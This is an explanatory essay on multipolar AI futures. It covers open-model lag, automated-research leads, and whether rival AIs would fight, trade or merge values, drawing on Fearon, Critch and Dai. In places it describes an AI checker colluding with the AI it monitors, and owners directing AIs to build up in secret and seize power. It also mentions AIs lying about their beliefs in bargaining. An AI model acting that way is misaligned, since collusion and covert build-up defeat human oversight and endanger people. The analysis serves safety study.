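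Some developers publish their models' weights, and the time these open-weight models take to catch up with the leader roughly shows how long the leader's abilities remain exclusive. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January and the gap eight points. It had earlier found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month figure depends on a generous test. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Dividing the eight-point gap by a rate of 14 points a year gives a lag of nearly seven months. Epoch adds that the real gap may be wider, since open models tend to do worse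 on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

Different tests can also give quite different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to calculate that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, had matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months older. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged models by usefulness instead, and considered two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

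### What automated research would change

At today's pace, a seven-week lead is worth about two points on Epoch's index. Suppose AI systems took over AI research and made progress ten times as fast. The leader would automate its research seven weeks before its rival and, in that time, make progress that would take more than a year at today's pace. Once the rival had automated too, it would still be seven weeks behind, but the gap would be about 19 points.

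Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The leader would thus be ahead by almost as much as GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. If that relationship still held, the leader's AIs could complete tasks about 14 times as long as its rival's could.

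Outsiders might not notice this happening. A company that had automated its research would have good reason to keep its best model for its own use, and published scores would then still show a close race after the company had pulled ahead.

The tenfold speed-up is only an illustration. If chips, electricity and long training runs limited the real speed-up to two- or threefold, a seven-week lead would still be modest. But we can't predict from the current gaps between developers whether the speed-up will be that small, because people still do much of the research that produces those gaps.

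### Whether several powers would last

If several powers reach superhuman ability together, one reason to expect them to last is that the weaker ones can combine against the strongest. If strengths add up, any two rivals together are stronger than a leader 1.26 times as strong as each of them, but it would take at least 17 rivals to stop a leader 16 times as strong as each. So a coalition can preserve a balance after a close race, but it has to form early, and its members must be able to see how strong the leader is getting.

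Foresight Institute wants people to deliberately keep power divided among many players. Its model is the US Constitution, which gave each official limited powers, set institutions against one another, and accepted slower government to avoid tyranny. AIs with different aims could similarly hold one another in check. Each would have a reason to protect the arrangement as long as it was small and gained from the others' work.

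That reason weakens as a power grows, because one that could defeat all the others combined would no longer need their goodwill. The argument therefore explains how a balance of power might last, but not what would stop one power from becoming that strong.

Those who expect a single winner think an AI could outgrow a balance of power more easily than human states have. Empires and large companies lose efficiency as they expand, because officials pursue their own interests and information gets lost on the way up. Copies of one AI that shared its aims and could exchange information almost instantly might avoid most of these losses. If size then brought faster growth, a small lead would keep widening. A leader that starts 1.26 times as strong as each of two rivals, and gains 10 per cent on them every year, becomes stronger than both combined in about five years.

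Expansion into space could make the outcome permanent, though any argument about this is very speculative. Attacking across interstellar distances would probably be hard, so a power settled around a distant star would be difficult to remove. If several powers sent out settlers, several would probably survive. But if one power could block its rivals' launches, it would get nearly all the resources without having to defeat those rivals on Earth.

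Several powers could also become one by agreement, without any of them defeating the others. They might build a joint successor that combines their values, or an enforcer that none of them could override. Either would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

### Many self-improving AIs under human control

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, fears that a world of many powerful AIs would be unstable even if each obeyed its owner. He expects the first such AIs to follow their makers' instructions, partly because that seems easier than giving an AI good values and partly because the people in charge like power. He doubts that whoever builds the first one will stop others from building their own. With AI improving fairly gradually, stopping them would take sabotage and constant monitoring, which could fail or set off a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

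More and more people would then control AIs that can improve themselves. Any of these people could tell their AI to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, grow stronger there and attack when it was ready. Herd thinks the first person to do this would probably win. He compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players.

The number of owners matters because it takes only one reckless owner to attempt a takeover. If each owner independently has a 1 per cent chance of attempting one in any year, the chance of at least one attempt is about 9 per cent a year with nine owners and 63 per cent with a hundred.

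Herd's critics replied that his premises conflict. If the first attacker wins, the first developer could have stopped everyone else. If stopping everyone else is too hard, an attacker can't win either, because new rivals will keep appearing. Herd answered that an attack can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so cautious leaders may put it off until the stakes are higher, and a worse person may then attack first. His answer seems fair, since a government might well refuse to risk nuclear war for a victory that a fanatic would gamble on.

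Other critics doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside a few areas like biological weapons. Some pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice. If a race to strike first would clearly end in disaster, the AIs should recognize this, warn their owners and look for a cooperative way out. Such advice helps when owners listen, but it does little to stop an owner who prefers to gamble despite the warning.

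Nine states have nuclear weapons and the world has survived so far, which is somewhat encouraging. One critic thought more nuclear states might even mean more deterrence, since an aggressor has to fear all the others. But deterrence works only if the victims can tell who attacked them and can still hit back. If an AI grew in secret and disabled its rivals in a single attack, they could do neither.

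None of the replies satisfied Herd. He thinks a handful of AIs under a few governments could coexist for a time, but not indefinitely unless they find ways to cooperate that no human has thought of. He hopes the first governments to control such systems will see the danger, agree to stop anyone from building more, and share the benefits widely enough for other countries to accept the ban.

Such a ban would be far easier to enforce if nobody could build up AI in secret. A large secret build-up would be hard at present, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, and Epoch could estimate the capacity of one in Inner Mongolia from outside. Herd's scenario becomes much more plausible once AIs can make their own chips and power in places nobody is monitoring.

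## What value-destroying conflict is, and why AIs would want to avoid it

Powers that share a planet will sometimes want the same things, and a great deal may depend on how they settle who gets them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines conflict as any Pareto-inefficient outcome in a mixed-motive situation, meaning one where some party could have done better without any other doing worse. This includes a war over the seabed, a lawsuit whose fees use up the money in dispute, and a fishery that rival fleets empty because none of them will hold back. It also includes smaller cases. An AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and later cancel all but one. If everybody's assistant did this, few people could get a table and the restaurants would be half empty.

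### Miscoordination and collusion

Hammond and colleagues use a different word, "miscoordination", for parties with the same aim that still fail, like the two drones that both fly to the eastern village. They produced an example by training two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the driving rules of different countries. One copy learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Both were meant to let the vehicle through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in only 2 of 40.

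AIs that avoid conflict with each other can still do harm by colluding. Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else or that people have good reason not to want. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and investigators found that adoption had raised margins by 28 per cent in some markets with only two competitors. Drivers paid for the stations' gains. Similarly, if a developer sets one AI to check another's work, the two could agree to overlook each other's faults.

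Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AIs get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which could get worse as AIs become more capable, because in those cases the AIs' aims are at odds with the result people want.

### How conflict destroys value

In a war, North and South would lose ships and power stations, and perhaps much of the seabed's metal too, if one AI fouled the area to keep the other from mining it. But much of the loss can come without any fighting. Building a fleet of armed drones uses metal and computing power that could have gone into something either state wanted, and if South's AI matches every drone that North's AI builds, neither state is any safer.

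Fear of attack also leads to rushed decisions. An AI that expects its rival to strike within minutes may have to respond before it can check whether an alarm is real. Hammond and colleagues worry that AI systems in military command could escalate a crisis quickly and by accident. They add that well-built systems might do better than human commanders because such systems could take in more information and judge their own uncertainty more accurately.

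Missed trades are easier to overlook because nothing visibly breaks. Suppose the seabed field is worth 100 units, and the two states could save 20 units a year by sharing North's refineries and South's power plants. If neither AI trusts the other enough to share, after five years the states will have lost as much as the whole field is worth. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, counts such missed gains alongside wasted resources. It argues that AIs that bargain badly could lose much of the value civilisation might one day create with the resources of space, even if nobody dies.

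Conflict also harms people outside it. Fishermen from a third country may lose their livelihood because of a war between North and South. No AI represents them in the negotiations, and the two AIs may not care about them.

How much harm a conflict does therefore depends on whose aims we measure it by. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* opens the Center on Long-Term Risk series in which Clifton and his co-authors discuss unendorsed conflict. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human ability or more.) It distinguishes conflict that is bad by people's standards from conflict that is bad by the AIs' own. A conflict is usually bad by both, since war destroys resources that almost anyone could use. But suppose that North's and South's AIs serve nobody and want only computing power. A war that poisoned the farmland and spared the data centres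 would be a catastrophe for people and do the AIs almost no harm. If the AIs instead spent half their chips on sabotaging each other's software, they would lose a great deal by their own standards, while people might lose nothing and could even benefit.

This matters for the argument that capable AIs would avoid conflict, because it appeals only to losses that the AIs themselves mind.

### Fearon's bargaining range

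The argument comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that both sides lose something by fighting. He argued that a deal could give each side what it expects to get from a war, without the losses. Many scholars had explained war by saying that leaders fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. That explains why a leader might prefer war to doing nothing, but not why he would prefer it to a deal.

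Suppose the seabed field is again worth 100 units. If the AIs fight, North's AI has a 0.6 probability of winning and taking the whole field. North loses 10 units in the war and South loses 15, whoever wins. Each AI counts its own state's losses in full and is neutral about risk.

- War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to North's AI.
- War is worth 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to South's AI.

North's AI does better by settling if North gets more than 50. South's AI does better by settling if South keeps more than 25, which leaves North with less than 75. So any split that gives North between 50 and 75 is better for both than war, and these splits make up the bargaining range. At 60 for North and 40 for South, each state gets what it would win on average by fighting, without the losses of a war.

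In general, if *p* is North's chance of winning and the costs are fractions of the prize, the range runs from *p* minus North's cost to *p* plus South's cost. Its width is the sum of the two costs, which is 25 units in this example. North's strength doesn't affect the width. If its chance of winning rose to 0.7, the range would run from 60 to 85, which is still 25 units. A stronger side can therefore expect a better deal, but it has just as much reason to settle. Higher costs widen the range, so more destructive weapons leave more room for a settlement, provided that both sides would suffer from them.

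The range of splits that both sides prefer to war is narrower, relative to the prize, when the stakes are high. If the field were worth 10,000 units and the losses from war were the same as before, both sides would prefer a split to war only if North got between 5,990 and 6,015 units, a range of 0.25% of the prize. An AI that misjudged its chance of winning by one percentage point would misjudge the value of fighting by 100 units, four times the width of that range. AIs that compete for something enormous, such as the resources of other solar systems, could be in this position. The range widens again if war damages the prize. If fighting ruined a tenth of the field, both sides would do better than war with any split that gave North between 5,390 and 6,415 units.

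### Four premises

Nothing in this arithmetic requires the parties to be states. It applies equally well to AIs, as long as they have aims and fighting costs them something. But a bargaining range alone doesn't produce a bargain. The argument that capable AIs would settle rather than fight needs four premises:

1. A settlement exists that all the parties prefer to fighting.
2. The parties know enough to find it.
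3. They can bind themselves to it.
4. They choose the same one.

Fearon's calculation supports only the claim that a settlement exists, not that the AIs would reach it. If both AIs were certain of winning, neither would accept a split that the other would offer, even though the true range would still be 50 to 75. If North's AI could safely break the deal once South's AI had disarmed, South's AI would be foolish to sign. And if North's AI insisted on 70 for itself while South's AI insisted on 45 for itself, they could fight even though either demand would produce a split inside the range.

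The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two routes by which AIs could end up in conflict, and at least one must apply if they fail to avoid it. In the first, "Conflict isn't Costly", there is no outcome that all the AIs would prefer to fighting. In the second, "Capabilities aren't Sufficient", the AIs are able to fight a war they would all regret but not able to avoid it, because they lack information, a way to bind themselves, or agreement on which settlement to pick.

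### When no settlement beats fighting

Two AIs can want the same prize without having directly opposed aims. Every unit of the field that North's AI gains in a negotiation is one that South's loses, but a war would leave them with 75 units between them instead of 100, and both would like to avoid that. Their aims are directly opposed only if every outcome that is better for one is worse for the other, including every outcome of a war. This could happen if one AI wanted a coral reef mined bare, the other wanted it untouched, and neither minded risk or cared about anything else, even its own ships. No agreement could then improve on war for both. By Hammond and colleagues' definition, a war between these two wouldn't count as conflict, because it is not Pareto-inefficient for them, even if it was very bad for everyone living nearby.

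Hardly any AI would care about one reef and nothing else. An AI might more easily come to value its rival's losses. Suppose that, in the seabed example, each AI dislikes every unit the other has half as much as it likes a unit of its own. To North's AI, the 60–40 split is now worth 60 − 20 = 40, and war, which on average leaves North with 50 units and South with 25, is worth 50 − 12.5 = 37.5. North's AI still prefers the split, but only slightly. The range of splits that both AIs prefer to war shrinks from 25 units to about 8, with North getting between 58.3 and 66.7. If each AI disliked the other's units as much as it liked its own, no split would beat war for both. If each cared about the other's units half as much as its own, the range would grow, with North getting between 25 and 100.

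Spite on one side does less damage. If South's AI were indifferent to North and North's AI disliked South's units as much as it liked its own, any split that gave North between 62.5 and 75 would still be better than war for both. The range disappears only if North's AI cares about nothing except South's loss, which Clifton calls pure spite in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*. He also describes an unforgiving AI, which would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two such AIs that prefer different settlements will fight indefinitely.

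Clifton considers these extremes quite unlikely and worries more about milder versions. Even a little spite narrows the range of deals that both AIs would accept. That leaves less room for bad information or clumsy negotiation, so a dispute they would otherwise have settled could become a war. Training that rewards an AI for beating others could produce such spite, as with the two vault guards. An AI might also learn spite from people. If it infers what its principal wants from how he behaves, it may copy the anger he shows in a quarrel, even though he would disown that anger on reflection.

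The range can also vanish when the harm of a war falls on people other than those who choose to fight it. Fearon noted that leaders sometimes enjoy the benefits of a war while their soldiers and citizens suffer the costs. He thought such cases very important in practice but set them aside to focus on states that act as a single rational party. AIs could be in the same position as those leaders. If all the harm of the seabed war fell on people and neither AI cared about them, both costs would be zero in the AIs' calculations, and the range would shrink to a single point, 60 for North. Neither AI would then have a reason to prefer a settlement to war, unless it disliked risk. In this case, aligning each AI with its own principal does help to prevent conflict, because an AI that cares about its people counts what a war would do to them, though it may still ignore the fishermen from the third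 country.

### Prizes that nobody can divide

Fearon's result also assumes that the parties can divide the prize finely enough to reach a split inside the range. Suppose the seabed field has room for only one mine, which only one state can run. The other state would get nothing, which is worse than what it expects from war, whether that is North's 50 or South's 25.

One solution is to compensate the loser. If North took the mine and gave South 35 units' worth of something else, such as electricity or a concession in another dispute, the result would be the same as a 65–35 split. Fearon points out that states have often traded territory for money. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

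The two AIs could also hold a lottery for the mine. If North had a 0.6 chance of winning, the lottery would be worth 60 to North's AI and 40 to South's, compared with 50 and 25 for war. Fearon reports that Mafia bosses seem to have avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

Lotteries would also work for AIs that love risk. Suppose the value each AI places on a share of the field rises with the square of that share, so half the field is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. Each would then prefer an even chance of getting the whole field to a guaranteed half. South's AI would need at least half the field before it preferred a split to war, and North's would need about 71 per cent, so no split could satisfy both. But each would prefer the lottery to war, because it offers the same gamble without the losses from fighting. In any dispute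 where fighting would make every party lose something by its own standards, they would all prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war.

The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. Clifton gives the example of two countries that draw lots for a holy site. After the draw, the loser gets nothing by keeping its word, so it has no reason not to fight unless something binds it. South's AI would be in the same position, since a war would still be worth 25 to it. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war. This seems right, because if AIs could bind themselves to a lottery or a payment, they would have a settlement better than fighting even when they couldn't divide the prize.

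There may be practical obstacles too. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle, the candidates could have taken turns, but Fearon doubts that anyone thought of proposing this and says it would have broken too many conventions to work. AIs might not care about such conventions, but the people they answer to might still refuse to let a lottery decide who controls a holy city.

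If the AIs can use payments and lotteries, a settlement exists unless at least one of them loses nothing by fighting. That could happen if their aims are directly opposed, if one is extremely spiteful, or if one doesn't care about the people who get hurt. Indifference seems the most worrying because it doesn't require unusual hatred of the rival. But even an indifferent AI would usually lose something it valued, such as chips or electricity, so a settlement would almost always exist.

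### Whether intelligence finds the settlement

If a settlement exists, we might expect very intelligent AIs to find it. The researcher Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AIs would be extremely good at cooperating with one another. The argument for it is that an AI clever enough to plan a naval campaign can also work out that a 60–40 split would leave it better off than fighting. It has good reason to study bargaining as carefully as weapons, and it could learn the mathematics without human help. AIs could also consider far more possible deals than human diplomats can, and check more closely whether the other side was keeping its promises.

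Baumann (2022) rejects this argument in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis at University College London. He agrees that cooperation is often useful to an AI, so one might expect AIs to learn it automatically in training. But he regards bargaining as "a distinct skill" that doesn't follow from intelligence or from success at learning other things.

Baumann notes that most of AI's famous successes with more than one player had come in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. A program can become the world's best player of such a game without ever cooperating with its opponent. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward, can also fail to teach cooperation. A system that grabs something from another player is rewarded immediately, but the harm to it comes later, when the other player changes its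 behaviour in response, and the system may never learn that the two are connected. Baumann also points out that intelligent people have repeatedly failed to avoid catastrophic wars.

The evidence from history is mixed. People who were good at building ships and bombs were not equally good at settling disputes. But some of the leaders who started wars expected others to suffer the consequences. AIs might also be able to do something like letting an enemy inspect a copy of their mind before signing a treaty, which no human leader could do. The evidence from games is even weaker when applied to superhuman AIs, because an AI that ran a state's mining and energy supply would have had to negotiate constantly, with plenty of chances to learn how.

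Unlike winning at chess, reaching a bargain requires the opponent's agreement, which even a better negotiator can't force from a stubborn opponent. This strengthens Baumann's case. As Baumann says, no method of learning can produce cooperation with an opponent that defects whatever one does. So as North's AI becomes more intelligent, it may better understand why South's AI refuses to settle but still be unable to persuade it to.

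The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows that a wide bargaining range may not guarantee peace. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the American and Soviet governments would both have seen total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and that each would probably have preferred complete surrender to war. If so, almost any settlement would have been better for both than war, yet they still came close to fighting. The Center thinks even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding war, because each might have held out for a different deal. An optimist could answer that the real leaders did find a settlement, and that more intelligent ones might have found it sooner and with less risk.

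Greater ability could also give AIs harder disputes to settle. Hammond and colleagues compare AIs that help people make peace to adults who stop children fighting but still have conflicts of their own. Rivals may also adopt AI to gain an advantage over each other, so improvements that help AIs negotiate could also make them more dangerous in a conflict.

The order in which AIs acquire their abilities may therefore matter as much as how capable they eventually become. Clifton suggests that early AIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they could examine a rival's inner workings or build successors that both sides could trust. Even AIs that knew how to build such successors might put it off if a rival could get ahead in the time it took. Suppose North's AI learned to disable South's power grid five years before either AI could prove its intentions to the other. During those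 five years, they would have to deal with each other much as human governments do, but with better weapons and less time to think.

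## Trading between differing values and merging them

In the seabed dispute, North's AI and South's AI wanted the same metals, so in a negotiation one could gain only what the other gave up. AIs that want different things may find it easier to agree. Suppose the two AIs later divide the resources of space equally, so that each holds 50 units near Earth and 50 around distant stars. North's AI wants to look after people who are alive now, so it values a near unit at 1 and a distant unit at 0.2. South's AI wants to found settlements far from everyone else, so it values a near unit at 0.2 and a distant unit at 1. Each AI values its own holdings at 50 + 10 = 60. If North's AI trades all its distant units for all of South's near ones, each AI will have 100 units of the kind it prefers, which it values at 100.

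Being able to swap also makes war less tempting. Suppose the winner of a war would take everything, worth 120 to either AI, and the fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. At even odds, war is worth 50 to each AI, compared with 60 for its original holdings and 100 for its holdings after the swap. The swap also makes overconfidence less likely to lead to war. If each AI put its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, it would expect 74 from war and would rather fight than keep its original holdings. It would prefer war to the swap only if it put its chance above about 92 per cent.

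Trade can help both AIs even if their tastes aren't opposite. Suppose both value a near unit at 1, but South's AI values a distant unit at 0.8 and North's still values it at 0.2. North's AI could trade its 50 distant units for 25 of South's near ones. The value of its holdings would rise from 60 to 75, and South's would rise from 90 to 105. If both AIs valued distant units at 0.2, no exchange could help both.

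### Objecting to what the other side does with its share

So far, we have assumed that neither AI minds how the other uses its resources, which is a strong assumption when their values differ. Suppose South's settlements run factory farms. North's people think the farms are cruel, so North's AI counts a loss of 1 for every distant unit that South's AI uses. In the original example, North's AI would now have 60 − 50 = 10 before the swap and 100 − 100 = 0 after it, so it would refuse to swap, although South's AI would still gain 40.

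The AIs could avoid this problem if South's AI didn't care much about the farms. If a settlement without farms were worth 0.9 per unit to it, they could swap on condition that South's AI built no farms. The result would be worth 100 to North's AI and 90 to South's, so both would do much better than at the start. This is a moral trade, a deal between parties with different moral views that each thinks makes the world better.

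But South's AI might value the farms for their own sake and see little point in settlements without them. A near unit is worth only 0.2 to South's AI, so North's AI would have to give it five near units for each distant unit it gave up. Even if North's AI then used the distant unit itself, it would gain only 1.2 from the deal and lose 5. Offers of compensation can also backfire, because an AI that expects its rival to compensate it for stopping something has a reason to start doing it.

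### Merging instead of trading

A swap settles who gets what today, but the AIs may have to bargain again whenever they discover a new resource or a new use for an old one. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggested that they might do better to merge, and compared them to two companies. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, and AIs that merge might also avoid the inefficiency that comes with a larger company.

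Two AIs could build a third AI that maximised a weighted average of their utilities, then give it all their information and property. They would need to check the new AI's aims only once, while building it, though they might not be able to. Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a singleton in this way.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can change their own aims. The members of a group could all adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted outsider to check that everyone had done so. He noticed that this might not produce a singleton, because once only two groups were left, there would be no outsider for both to trust.

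The name "values handshake" comes from *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (Alexander, 2017), a short story in which a newly built AI works out that an older and stronger AI probably exists somewhere in the universe. It simulates this rival to negotiate a surrender in advance. The simulated rival explains that it had the same fear when it woke up, and that superintelligences can protect themselves by promising to respect the values of any weaker ones that make the same promise. Some pairs go further and adopt an average of their two value systems. Because few value systems are exact opposites, each AI gives up a little in exchange for near-certainty that its values will survive.

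A reader of the story objected that this assumes the AIs value each extra unit less as they get more. An AI that wants paperclips, and values the billionth as much as the first, would rather have a 50.001 per cent chance of a universe full of paperclips than a guarantee of half a universe. The objection doesn't hold if war would be wasteful, as it was over the seabed, or if a swap would leave the AI with more than half of what it wants.

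In a later essay, quoted on the glossary page *Values handshakes*, Alexander imagined a human-built AI that wants paperclips and an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could divide the universe by treaty, or they could both rewrite themselves as an AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". The merged AI could use each resource for whichever product it suited better, without trading, and would respond to any attacker as a single agent.

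These proposals assume that an AI has something like a list of utilities that another AI could read and average with its own. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) objects that AIs increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions, in which case merging their values would be little easier than merging two people's. This is a serious problem for AIs like today's, whose aims are spread through a neural network in ways nobody can yet read reliably. AIs might avoid this problem by training a new system on goals they wrote together, but they would then face the usual difficulty of making an AI want what its makers intended. They could also trade in the ordinary way instead, which already gives each AI 100 in the space example.

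In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that an AI that people can shut down or correct probably couldn't merge with one they can't. If merging made AIs more competitive, developers who kept their AIs under human control would be at a disadvantage.

### Where the weights come from

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi helps explain why a merged AI would maximise a weighted sum. Harsanyi showed that if a group's choices under risk are as consistent as those of its members, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply the idea to a machine that acts for two principals. If the principals have the same beliefs, every efficient policy for the machine maximises some fixed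 weighted sum of their utilities.

We can see why on a graph where each possible policy is a point, with North's utility on the horizontal axis and South's on the vertical. The machine can choose randomly between two policies, and varying the odds fills in the straight line between their points, so the region of possible results has no dents. An efficient policy lies on the upper right edge of this region. A straight line can therefore touch the region at that point without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the ratio of the two weights.

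The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. A machine that cared only about North could be efficient, but South's AI would never agree to build it. Each AI will accept only a merger that gives it at least as much as it could get without merging, so an AI with better weapons can insist on a larger weight, whether or not that is fair.

Small changes in the weights can have no effect or a large one. In the space example, a merged AI with equal weights would use all the near units for North's aims and all the distant ones for South's, as in the swap. It would do the same even if North's aims had four times the weight of South's. At 5 to 1, a distant unit would count equally whichever side's aims it was used for (0.2 × 5 = 1), and above that ratio the merged AI would use everything for North.

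Suppose North's AI were strong enough to expect 105 without a merger. It would reject any ratio below 5 to 1, and South's AI would reject any ratio above it, because it would get nothing. At exactly 5 to 1, the merged AI wouldn't care who got the distant units, so the two could add an instruction to use 25 of them for North and 75 for South, giving North's AI its 105 and South's AI 75. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) lists among the gaps in his theory that an efficient agent with agreed weights may still leave one party with less than it would get by walking away.

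Alexander's "60-40 mix" has a similar problem. If a unit of matter makes one paperclip or one thumbtack, and the merged AI gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it will make only paperclips, because a paperclip adds more to its total utility than a thumbtack does. The weights can produce a 60–40 division if each extra paperclip or thumbtack matters less than the last. For example, if each side's utility is the logarithm of what it gets, the merged AI divides the universe exactly 60–40.

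Dai noticed the difficulty two months after his original proposal. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples, and neither places any value on a smaller share. A merged AI that added up their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if only slightly. If both AIs knew in advance which goal that was, the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. It would agree only if it had close to an even chance of achieving its goal, but under standard decision theory, an agent can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes.

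Dai concluded that AIs might have to merge into an agent that is irrational by the usual definition. More simply, they could toss the coin first and then build an agent that pursues the winner's goal. Critch and Russell allow for this by assuming that their machine can choose at random between whole policies at the start. As with the lottery for the seabed mine, the AIs still need some way to make the loser abide by the result.

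### Merging AIs that disagree about facts

Two AIs might also refuse to merge because they have different beliefs. In another of Dai's examples, they find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Each try at the combination costs a dollar, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. On its own, each would expect 2.7 from trying its combination, so it would spend the dollar on a try. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from a try, and spend the dollar on the alternative. Both AIs would foresee this and stay separate.

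Critch's two papers show how an efficient agent would handle such disagreements. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each gets a utility of 20 from half of it and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy, even though neither cares about the colour.

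No robot with fixed weights can follow that policy. If it gives Alice's utility more than two-thirds of the weight, it gives her the cake whatever its colour. If it gives her utility less than one-third, it always gives Bob the cake. For any weight in between, it cuts the cake in half.

The general result is that an efficient agent scores each action by adding two terms, one for each party:

*weight* × *probability the party gave to what has happened* × *utility the party would now expect*

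The agent uses each party's own beliefs to work out how much that party would gain. It also shifts weight towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the agent has seen. Suppose the two parties start with equal weights, and North's AI gave a probability of 0.8 to an event that then happened, while South's gave it 0.2. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. If another event to which they gave the same probabilities then happens, the ratio becomes 16 to 1. When both parties have the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, and we get Harsanyi's fixed weights again.

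A scientist uses the same arithmetic to shift confidence towards the theory that predicted the data better, but here it also changes whose values the agent serves. Critch remarks that a person whose mind worked like this might feel that observing the world had answered a moral question.

In the space example, a ratio of 4 to 1 changes nothing, because the merged AI still uses the distant units for South. At 16 to 1, it uses everything for North, so South's AI gets nothing after two bad predictions. South's AI would still have agreed to those terms, because each AI expects to gain from them. Before the two events, North's AI sees a 64 per cent chance that both will go as it predicts, which would give it 120, a 32 per cent chance that only one will, which would give it 100, and a 4 per cent chance that neither will, which would give it nothing. It therefore expects 108.8, compared with 100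 if the weights stay equal. South's AI expects both events to go the other way, so it also expects 108.8.

Whether South's AI would still accept the agreement after losing depends on what it has left. If it handed over all its property and shut down, it can't object. But if South still has its own fleet, and its AI can expect 50 from a war, the AI has a good reason to break the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefits depend on whether the principals stay "willing to uphold the contract" after one of them has lost a bet.

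The AIs could reduce the temptation by agreeing to limit their bets so that neither ever gets less than the 50 it could expect from war. After two bad predictions, South's AI would then keep 50 distant units, and North's would get 110. Each AI would expect 104.4 at the start, so the limit halves their gain from betting but leaves the loser with no reason to fight.

It is also doubtful that such bets make the parties better off. Someone who thinks the cake is equally likely to be red or green expects the second policy to give Alice and Bob 15 each, less than the 20 they would get from half a cake. The policy looks better to both only because they hold different beliefs, which can't both be right. Critch assumes that the parties already know each other's opinions and still disagree. Very capable AIs that shared their evidence might end up with nearly the same beliefs, and the weights would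 then hardly change. If one AI knew something the other didn't, it might trade the information for a larger weight, but it might also lie about what it believed or about how well it could do without a deal.

### How many value systems would be best

Trade is a reason to want several value systems in the world, but each additional one may also create a new conflict. *The value of moral diversity*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that between 10,000 and one million people should hold power after a rapid advance in AI, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do today. The estimate is based only on how close the future would come to the best possible one, and leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power.

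In Forethought's main model, most powerful people are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life near home and care little about distant galaxies. A few are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with flourishing beings and whose values Forethought assumes are correct. A few others are "rivals", who want distant resources for an incompatible purpose, such as keeping space empty. All three groups buy resources at an auction. Easygoers bid for the Milky Way and its neighbours, just as North's AI preferred near units, so the bodhisattvas and rivals can buy the rest cheaply. The future's value is the share of those remaining resources that the bodhisattvas get.

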